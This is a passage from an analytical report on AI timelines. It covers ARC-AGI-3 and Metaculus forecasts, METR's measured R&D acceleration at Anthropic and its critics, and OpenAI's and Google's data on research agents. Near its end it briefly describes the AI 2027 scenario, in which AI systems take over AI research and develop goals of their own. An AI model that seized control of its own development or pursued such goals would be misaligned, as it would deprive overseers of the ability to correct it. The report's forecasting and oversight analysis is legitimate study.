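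| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki, 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the easier question slipped by 16 months, while the date for the harder one barely moved. The easier question's date had already slipped from January 2026, the median The Decoder once reported for weakly general AI. That median was about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020, but the month passed without weakly general AI.

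The median can move later just because time passes, even if forecasters have not lost confidence in AI. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that the system would appear by early January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. Removing that share and rescaling the rest moves the median to mid-2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so forecasters seem to have become somewhat more optimistic about the remaining criteria. The calculation is crude, and the group of forecasters also changed a little. None of these copies reflects Astra's results, which came out in September.

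The wait may also be longer because someone has to run all four tests on one system, and companies have little financial incentive to master a 1984 video game. The median is a forecast of when a system will meet these exact conditions, which could be well after one is first capable of meeting them.

### Conditions for a convincing demonstration

People can read too much into a result if they don't know what the system practised, how much help it had, or whether one model did everything. The two tests guard against this to different degrees.

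| Condition | ARC-AGI-3 | Weakly general AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion fixed beforehand | Yes, but ARC Prize added a second official harness after launch | Yes, in 2020 |
| Unseen tasks | Private games | New conversations, but a famous video game |
| One system for all parts | One model, but only one kind of task | Required, across four kinds of task |
| Stated amount of help | Two labelled harnesses | Limits on practice and inputs, little about software |
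| Independent checking | ARC Prize runs the test | A credible statement from the developer can be enough |

A test that kept its tasks private, as ARC-AGI-3 does, and varied them as widely as Metaculus does would be more convincing than either. It would be expensive, because someone would have to keep writing new tasks of many kinds and pay people to attempt them.

If the criterion is fixed in advance, a system may satisfy its wording without having the ability the criterion was meant to test. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reproduces five principles for AI prizes proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber. One requires a winner to meet an absolute standard, not just beat the other entrants. Another lets judges apply the spirit of the rules over the letter, which protects against loopholes but also gives a sceptical judge room to refuse any winner. A reasonable compromise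 is to let judges disqualify a result only for reasons they listed beforehand, such as leaked test questions.

### Moving goalposts and imperfect proxies

Many people complain that whenever AI passes a test, researchers decide the test never measured intelligence and write a harder one. ARC Prize is on the third version of its test and is planning successors. Metaculus has also retitled its question about weakly general AI, which used to be called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A system that met the question's criteria would once have been called AGI.

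Writing a harder test is reasonable as long as the result on the old one still counts. *ARC-AGI-3* explicitly describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as a moving target, and ARC Prize has acknowledged that Astra surpassed human efficiency on the games. It is fair to accuse people of changing the standard if they predicted that AI could not learn new games as efficiently as humans and now treat the achievement as trivial.

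The opposite complaint is that a system can pass a proxy test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. The earlier versions support this, since AI systems reached high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without being able to learn every skill a person can. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore not be very surprising even if AGI were still distant. Astra's result should mainly change the minds of people who had long timelines because they believed AI cannot learn from a few attempts.

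Proxies can also make AI look weaker than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 even though, as OpenAI notes, it had completed *Pokémon FireRed* using only what appeared on the screen. The score was low largely because the model lost its earlier reasoning during the test, which does not normally happen in OpenAI's products. Within weeks, it would have been wrong to conclude from this score that AI could not learn unfamiliar games.

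ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Setting a pass mark for these in advance will be harder, because the value of a new idea often becomes clear only after other people have tried to use it.

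## Anthropic's measured acceleration

It may be hard to set a threshold for recursive self-improvement, but its early stages should speed up progress. A company that relies heavily on AI systems to help build their successors should start improving its models faster than it used to. METR looked for this change at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025.

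A change of pace can change a forecast more than another year on the same trend line, because fewer people expected it. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

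### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

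METR's access had limits. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and, partway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR worked only from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models itself.

The scores of those unreleased models were the most useful information that outsiders had lacked. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as released models by using the date most Anthropic employees gained access. Anyone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a single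 jump in an otherwise steady trend.

### How a capabilities index works

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices combine results from many benchmarks by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. The basic formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where p is the model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A statistical fit chooses the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the known scores. The curve has the same shape as the one METR uses for time horizons, but the difficulty comes from the scores themselves instead of from the time people need.

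An invented example shows how the fit links different tests. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50% on it, a model at 160 scores 73%, and a model at 170 scores 88%. If the model at 160 scores 50% on a newer benchmark, that benchmark has a difficulty of 160. Researchers can use it to measure models for which the old benchmark is too easy, and they can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

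The method becomes less precise as models approach full marks. On the benchmark in the example, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to less than one index point, but a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to about five. A few mislabelled questions could therefore substantially shift the estimate for a very strong model. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so this problem most affects the newest models, which are the ones needed to judge whether progress has sped up.

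There is also no independent check that ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points at the bottom. The spacing depends on assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. If those assumptions stretch the top of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration. Time horizons have a similar weakness, as Fithian found when he compared 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

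### How much faster

METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty, which matter at least as much. The table combines figures from Bot Mutiny and Brinsa with one that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) takes from the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

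| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Every version gives a figure above 1, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. But most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and an increase of 1.1 times would hardly be worth reporting. METR's team was not unanimous in its overall judgement, which also draws on evidence other than the index, much of which METR could not publish.

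METR's result is the ratio of the recent rate of progress to the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, so it depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If Anthropic was unusually slow in the earlier period, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The ratio falls from 1.9 for Anthropic alone to 1.4 for all developers, which suggests that this may be part of the explanation. If recent growth was the same in both analyses, the earlier growth rate was about 36% higher for the industry than for Anthropic. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did.

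The measured acceleration also depends on the date chosen for the break. In April 2026, Anthropic fitted trends to its own scores up to Claude Mythos Preview. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9 times) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.3 times) with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The second increase is so large because the period after the break includes little more than the jump to Mythos Preview.

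A single jump is weak evidence of a new trend. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through the earlier models, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. But Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the same line. The later unreleased models in METR's newer data made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

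In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the whole industry. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models. Developers introduced these models in late 2024, well within METR's earlier period, so the switch to them does not obviously explain a second change a year later. The switch does show that a better training method can speed up progress without any AI system doing research.

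Like time horizons, all these measures favour tasks with checkable answers, so the index could speed up while judgement improves at its old pace. METR lists this as one reason its estimate may be too high. But it also has evidence that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

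### Looking for the cause

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Compute has been the usual explanation for progress in AI, so better methods would have to account for much more of the acceleration.

As a rough calculation, suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add a factor of three, as in the industry figures from earlier sections. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace requires growth of 12², or 144-fold, a year. Training compute still supplies only a factor of four, so algorithms have to supply a factor of 36 instead of three, which means improving about 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's own figures may differ from the industry's, but the calculation shows why METR considered a clear acceleration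 surprising. METR had expected such an acceleration to require a large increase in some other input.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

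The interviews suggest that AI and hiring both contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### Counting code and asking staff

Anthropic's June 2026 paper, *When AI builds itself*, has more direct data on individual work. It reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

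In July, METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code might mean for a researcher's total output. The simplest version assumes that a researcher spent a share β of the time on coding before AI, and that coding and other work combine as

uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code output. If β is one half and M is eight, uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Other standard economic models gave 2.75 to 2.91. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the range falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. All of these exceed two, but only if a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. AI may write longer programs to do the same job, and only Anthropic has the data to check.

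Staff estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their work. By October the average estimate was about 12 times, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers.

Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic was improving its models 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a research project's time originally goes to staff work and half to waiting for experiments to run. Making the staff work 12 times as fast shortens the project to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its original length, so the project goes about 1.85 times as fast. The equal split is invented, but it shows how staff could work 12 times as fast while the company's research speeds up only about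 twofold.

When METR published a survey of AI users in May 2026, it described surveys as a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because respondents find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026). That month it also criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey in its February 2026 risk report, which had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

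The same doubts apply to surveys that make AI look weak. Todd argued in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that researchers' gains were probably too small to explain the jump to Mythos Preview. In an internal survey, only one of 18 Anthropic researchers thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist, but a sample that small is weak evidence either way.

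### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings and published an explainer of them. Less than three weeks after METR's report came out, he had changed his mind about the role of AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI probably explains much less of the acceleration than METR believes.

His main alternative is experimental compute, the computation researchers use to test ideas before the main training run. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. When Tadepalli doubled the growth of experimental compute in a model by Greenblatt, the model predicted that capabilities would improve 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in how much AI helps researchers. He thinks such an increase is extremely likely, because a sensible company would give researchers more computation when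 AI lets them test more ideas.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as the explanation requires. In his explainer, he assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast, which gave an overall speed-up from AI of about 1.6 in Greenblatt's model. He later calculated what a company would be willing to give up for a gain of that size.

His results fit the rule that making every researcher s times as fast is worth as much as employing s² times as many. Speed is worth more than numbers because people who work in parallel duplicate some effort and have to wait for each other's results. With s equal to 7, the company could keep one researcher in 49 and still do as much research as its full staff did without AI. It should therefore prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. The corresponding exponent for experimental compute is about 1.25.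 Since 7^1.25 is about 11, the company should also be willing to give up 91% of that compute to keep those models.

Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades, and OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. They estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Running the rule backwards gives

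s = (1/0.6)^(1/2) ≈ 1.3 for headcount

s = (1/0.7)^(1/1.25) ≈ 1.3 for compute

The table sets these answers beside the sevenfold assumption.

| Speed-up of each researcher | Equivalent loss of headcount | Equivalent loss of experimental compute | Overall speed-up in Greenblatt's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 98% | 91% | about 1.6 times |
| 1.3 times | 40% | 30% | 1.10 to 1.12 times |

Asking about trade-offs is probably a better way to measure productivity than asking for multiples, because it makes people think about what they would lose and doesn't suggest large numbers. Tadepalli guesses that many people who would call themselves 12 times as productive would not say they were 1,100% more productive. But 1.3 is probably too low to explain METR's result. OpenAI asked about the gain over GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that already helped researchers considerably. METR compared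 Anthropic's recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, when AI helped much less. OpenAI's survey leaves out whatever researchers gained in between, and it covers a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

His two corrections also leave part of the acceleration unexplained, since multiplying 1.24 for experimental compute by 1.11 for AI gives about 1.4, well short of 1.9. If experimental compute did contribute 1.24, other factors must contribute about 1.5, which is close to the 1.6 that Tadepalli could explain only if researchers were seven times as fast. The remainder could come from hiring or from faster growth in experimental compute than he assumed, or the measured acceleration could be too high. His total does match the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers' models, so there is little left to explain if that comparison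 is the most reliable one.

Part of the disagreement is about which gains to credit to AI. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, the extra experiments would not have happened without AI. Someone estimating how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI should therefore count at least some of the experiments' benefit as AI's contribution. To judge whether AI's work alone could keep speeding up progress, however, they should count that benefit separately, because more experiments need more chips, which take time and money to obtain.

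Google DeepMind's recovery gives Tadepalli another reason to doubt that AI's help with research is already decisive. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped regarding the company as a leading developer, partly because they believed OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with their research. Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon then closed much of the gap on public benchmarks. That is hard to explain if AI assistance matters more than anything else, because the companies with the best internal models should have been pulling away. Tadepalli accepts that Google may still be behind on models it has not released.

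### What outsiders can check

More data on experimental compute and algorithmic progress could help settle the dispute, but little of it is public. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and that the report's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Publishing everything might not produce agreement, because METR and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

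Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is the hardest part of the case to verify.

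METR's record gives some grounds for that trust. It had no financial stake in the answer, its staff began with the opposite expectation, and in May it had publicly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose that access by criticizing their redactions.

Anthropic's public estimates were lower, though they do not all measure the same thing. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up research, but put the speed-up below twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.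 Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

The difference between slightly under two and slightly over two matters mainly because Anthropic tied its safety policy to such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

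McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood under its safety policy. Later in November, Naam observed that Anthropic had still not released data as detailed as OpenAI's on how AI performs in its research.

### Faster research and automated research

Anthropic's staff still direct the research. They told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers described early "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. METR's report is therefore evidence that human-directed research has sped up at one company, but it does not demonstrate a precursor of automated research.

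That still matters, because AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do the research alone. METR had criticized Anthropic in May for overlooking this possibility in its risk report. A company that waits until AI can do research alone before taking precautions could miss much of the acceleration.

The finding should shorten a forecast more if the pace keeps rising than if it settles at its new level. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace for three years, it will make six years of progress by its earlier standard. If the pace doubles every year, from two to four to eight times the old pace, it will make 14 years of progress in the same time. The data since October 2025 fit a single increase in the growth rate reasonably well, but the individual models are too few and too noisy to establish with any confidence whether the rate is still growing.

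The pace will keep rising only if the research speedup from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks.

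Some forecasters nevertheless moved their dates for superhuman AI much earlier after the report. Tadepalli replies that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI system could become an excellent AI researcher and still lack the data or practical experience needed to match top experts in other fields. People who expect a long delay between automated AI research and superhuman AI mostly expect it for this reason, and faster benchmark progress at Anthropic gives them little reason to change their minds.

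## OpenAI's and Google's records of real research work

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how often AI agents succeed at its researchers' own tasks. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

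### The research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced both deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company therefore named its goal eleven months ahead, which is better than choosing one to suit a finished system. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction people may give it, so an agent that completed one three-day task in ten, with a researcher correcting it every hour, would arguably qualify.

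OpenAI also checked the results itself, using an "agentic classifier", an AI system that judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the last six months of data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks would take a person a day at most, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days.

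Forecasters disagree about how significant the announcement is. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the probability of a similar milestone at only 43%, because that milestone requires an "autonomous" system and OpenAI's intern may not qualify.

Plenty of evidence shows that researchers rely on agents. By mid-August, agents across OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Experiments per person were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown. Fewer people were coming to the office hours where colleagues help with technical problems, and one team had stopped holding them. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents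 wrote.

All this supports a modest reading of the claim, that agents do useful research tasks under human supervision. It is much weaker evidence that agents can do such tasks reliably by themselves, which is how many readers would understand "automated".

### Success without help

In November, OpenAI published figures for tasks that agents completed on their own. Researchers had given the agents these tasks in real work, and each task's length is an estimate of how long a person would need. For many of its own tasks, METR pays people to attempt them and times how long they take.

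The two published rates also give a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal time horizon. The calculation below uses METR's logistic formula and assumes that tasks in each range take the geometric midpoint of that range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
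| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is reasonably stable because it is close to the length of the measured tasks. The 80% horizon is much shorter than those tasks, so it depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If October's rates had been 48% and 33%, the 50% horizon would not be much longer, at 2.6 hours, but the 80% horizon would double to 34 minutes.

Success also varies widely by kind of work, a pattern OpenAI calls a "jagged frontier". The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

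| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models for users. Success rates also varied across broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of research infrastructure tasks. Differences in task length may explain some of this variation.

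An average understates how much the weak areas matter. As agents take over the easier work, people spend more of their time on the rest, and that work increasingly determines how fast the whole project moves. OpenAI expects this, and also expects computing capacity to become more of a constraint.

The data could make agents look either better or worse than they are. Researchers probably give agents tasks they expect the agents to handle, which raises the success rate. The classifier may also count some failures as successes, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that a person later has to correct. But a task doesn't count as an unaided success if a person corrects the agent even once. If the September and November reports counted successes in the same way, including assisted successes would more than double the spring success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

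### Google's findings

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report published with its newest model in October, concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research and development. Some components are becoming automated, but humans remain involved. FutureSearch notes that Google lists its critical capability levels for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached, and gives a roughly 31% chance that Google will report reaching one before the end of 2027.

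The finding is Google's judgement of its own work. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant. He also warns that such holistic assessments work only at a company with a strong safety culture. Google has some incentive to find little acceleration, since crossing a threshold would bring scrutiny, but OpenAI's data show similar limits even though OpenAI was announcing a milestone.

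### Naam's two comparisons

The internal figures are far below what benchmarks suggest. To calculate the gap, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and divided them by the horizons from each company's own work, all at 80% success. He did this both for each company's own models and for the best models available anywhere on 1 September.

| Benchmark-based estimate, relative to internal horizon | OpenAI | Google |
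|---|---|---|
| For the company's own models | 33 times | 41 times |
| For the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the two published success rates imply.

The comparison with each company's own models is fairer. If Naam used the same internal horizons throughout, the benchmark-based estimates for those models are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, and the frontier estimate is roughly four times as long. The 33-fold gap therefore reflects only the difference between benchmarks and real work, while the 133-fold gap also includes a difference between models.

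OpenAI's agents completed almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, so the 33-fold gap, though very large, does not mean that agents fail at nearly everything longer than 12 minutes. When success falls slowly with task length, a moderate failure rate on short tasks is enough to make the 80% horizon short.

Some gap is also to be expected. Lee notes that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that people can disagree about whether someone did the job well. Human time also means something different in the two settings. If an OpenAI researcher who knows the project needed only a fifth of the time METR's outside professionals would take, that alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to about sevenfold. The fifth is only an illustration, and nobody has timed both groups on the same tasks.

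### Three replies

Naam's article lists three replies from critics, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure to convert into time horizons. This is a good reason to distrust the frontier comparison. If β is 1, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of 107 hours, almost three working weeks, but METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

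The gap is smaller without the index, but it remains. METR's rough 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of two to four hours, depending on the slope. That is 10 to 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, even though OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain part of the frontier comparison if Anthropic had the best models in September, but it cannot explain the 33-fold gap, because the benchmark estimate and the internal record compared there are both for OpenAI's models.

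Anthropic might still have a longer internal horizon than its competitors, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes this plausible. But Anthropic has not released comparable task data, and people still direct its research. Anthropic could lead OpenAI and still have a large gap between its benchmark scores and its own research.

The most serious reply is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix, or to find data that don't exist. Somebody has completed each of METR's timed tasks, so few benchmark failures have this cause. Impossible tasks matter especially at the 80% success threshold, because if a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 80%.

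The calculation below uses OpenAI's published rates to test this. It assumes that the same share of tasks is impossible at every length, removes those tasks, and estimates the 80% horizon for the rest.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
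| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

Even if 30% of tasks were impossible, the October horizon would be only about five times as long, shrinking a 33-fold gap to about sevenfold. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it. They affect the trend much more.

### A low level and a fast trend

AI systems could perform poorly on real research work now and still be improving quickly. If the gap between their time horizons on benchmarks and on real work stayed at 33-fold, and both horizons doubled every five months, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about two years.

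Naam argues that the gap is growing instead. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The top row of the table supports this, since its doubling time of 19 months is several times METR's. But if a fixed share of the tasks were impossible, they would hide much of the improvement at 80%. If that share were 20%, the same data would give a doubling time of six months. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend that depends on a few percentage points.

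In the published data, the horizon at 50% success rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023 and faster than its trend since 2019.

Changes in the tasks complicate all of these estimates. According to the Russian report on OpenAI's findings, the company warned that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The success rates understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to avoid.

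Faster agents also need not mean faster overall progress. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's figure for the frontier since late 2024 is 14. The periods and indices differ, but the 17% gap is far smaller than the near-doubling METR measured at Anthropic. Over the same months, OpenAI's researchers began using agents much more. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September.

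If the 50% trend continued, unaided agents would reach a horizon of three working days, or 24 hours, after about 3.4 more doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take 17 months from October 2026, until March 2028, the month in which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. Unaided agents would by then complete only half of the multi-day tasks that OpenAI's definition of an intern mentions.

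For 80% success, the same calculation gives about ten years if every task is possible and two and a half years if a fifth are impossible. Someone who needs reliable agents therefore learns little from these data about when to expect them. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many of the failed tasks a skilled person could have completed.

### Whole research projects

Even an agent that succeeded at every separate task might not be able to carry out a research project, which also requires deciding what to try and when a result is convincing. AI agents still seem weak at choosing what to try. The Decoder reports that when METR tested them on the public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of their ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. The human contributors had spent most of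 their time on ideas that failed, so choosing better ideas would save a lot of work.

According to the Russian report, staff at OpenAI, too, say that most of the key ideas still come from people. The company's post-training and safety researchers said people had come up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped implement them. Pre-training researchers, who work on the main run in which a model learns from text, had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another still trusted his own judgement more than Codex's about which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

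## AI 2027 and its revised dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. One of its central questions is how long people will keep having the best research ideas. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within about a year. The group has since revised its dates several times and explained why, so readers can check how much of each change came from new evidence and how much from new assumptions.

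### The storyline and the medians

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the co-authors, summarizes the scenario. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. The resulting feedback takes AI past human level around the middle of that year and to superintelligence by early 2028.

Any story this specific is unlikely to come true in detail. In the podcast interview AXRP *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals they have in the story. The scenario's dates were also earlier than the authors' central estimates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the mode, or most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2028,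 and Lifland's was 2031.

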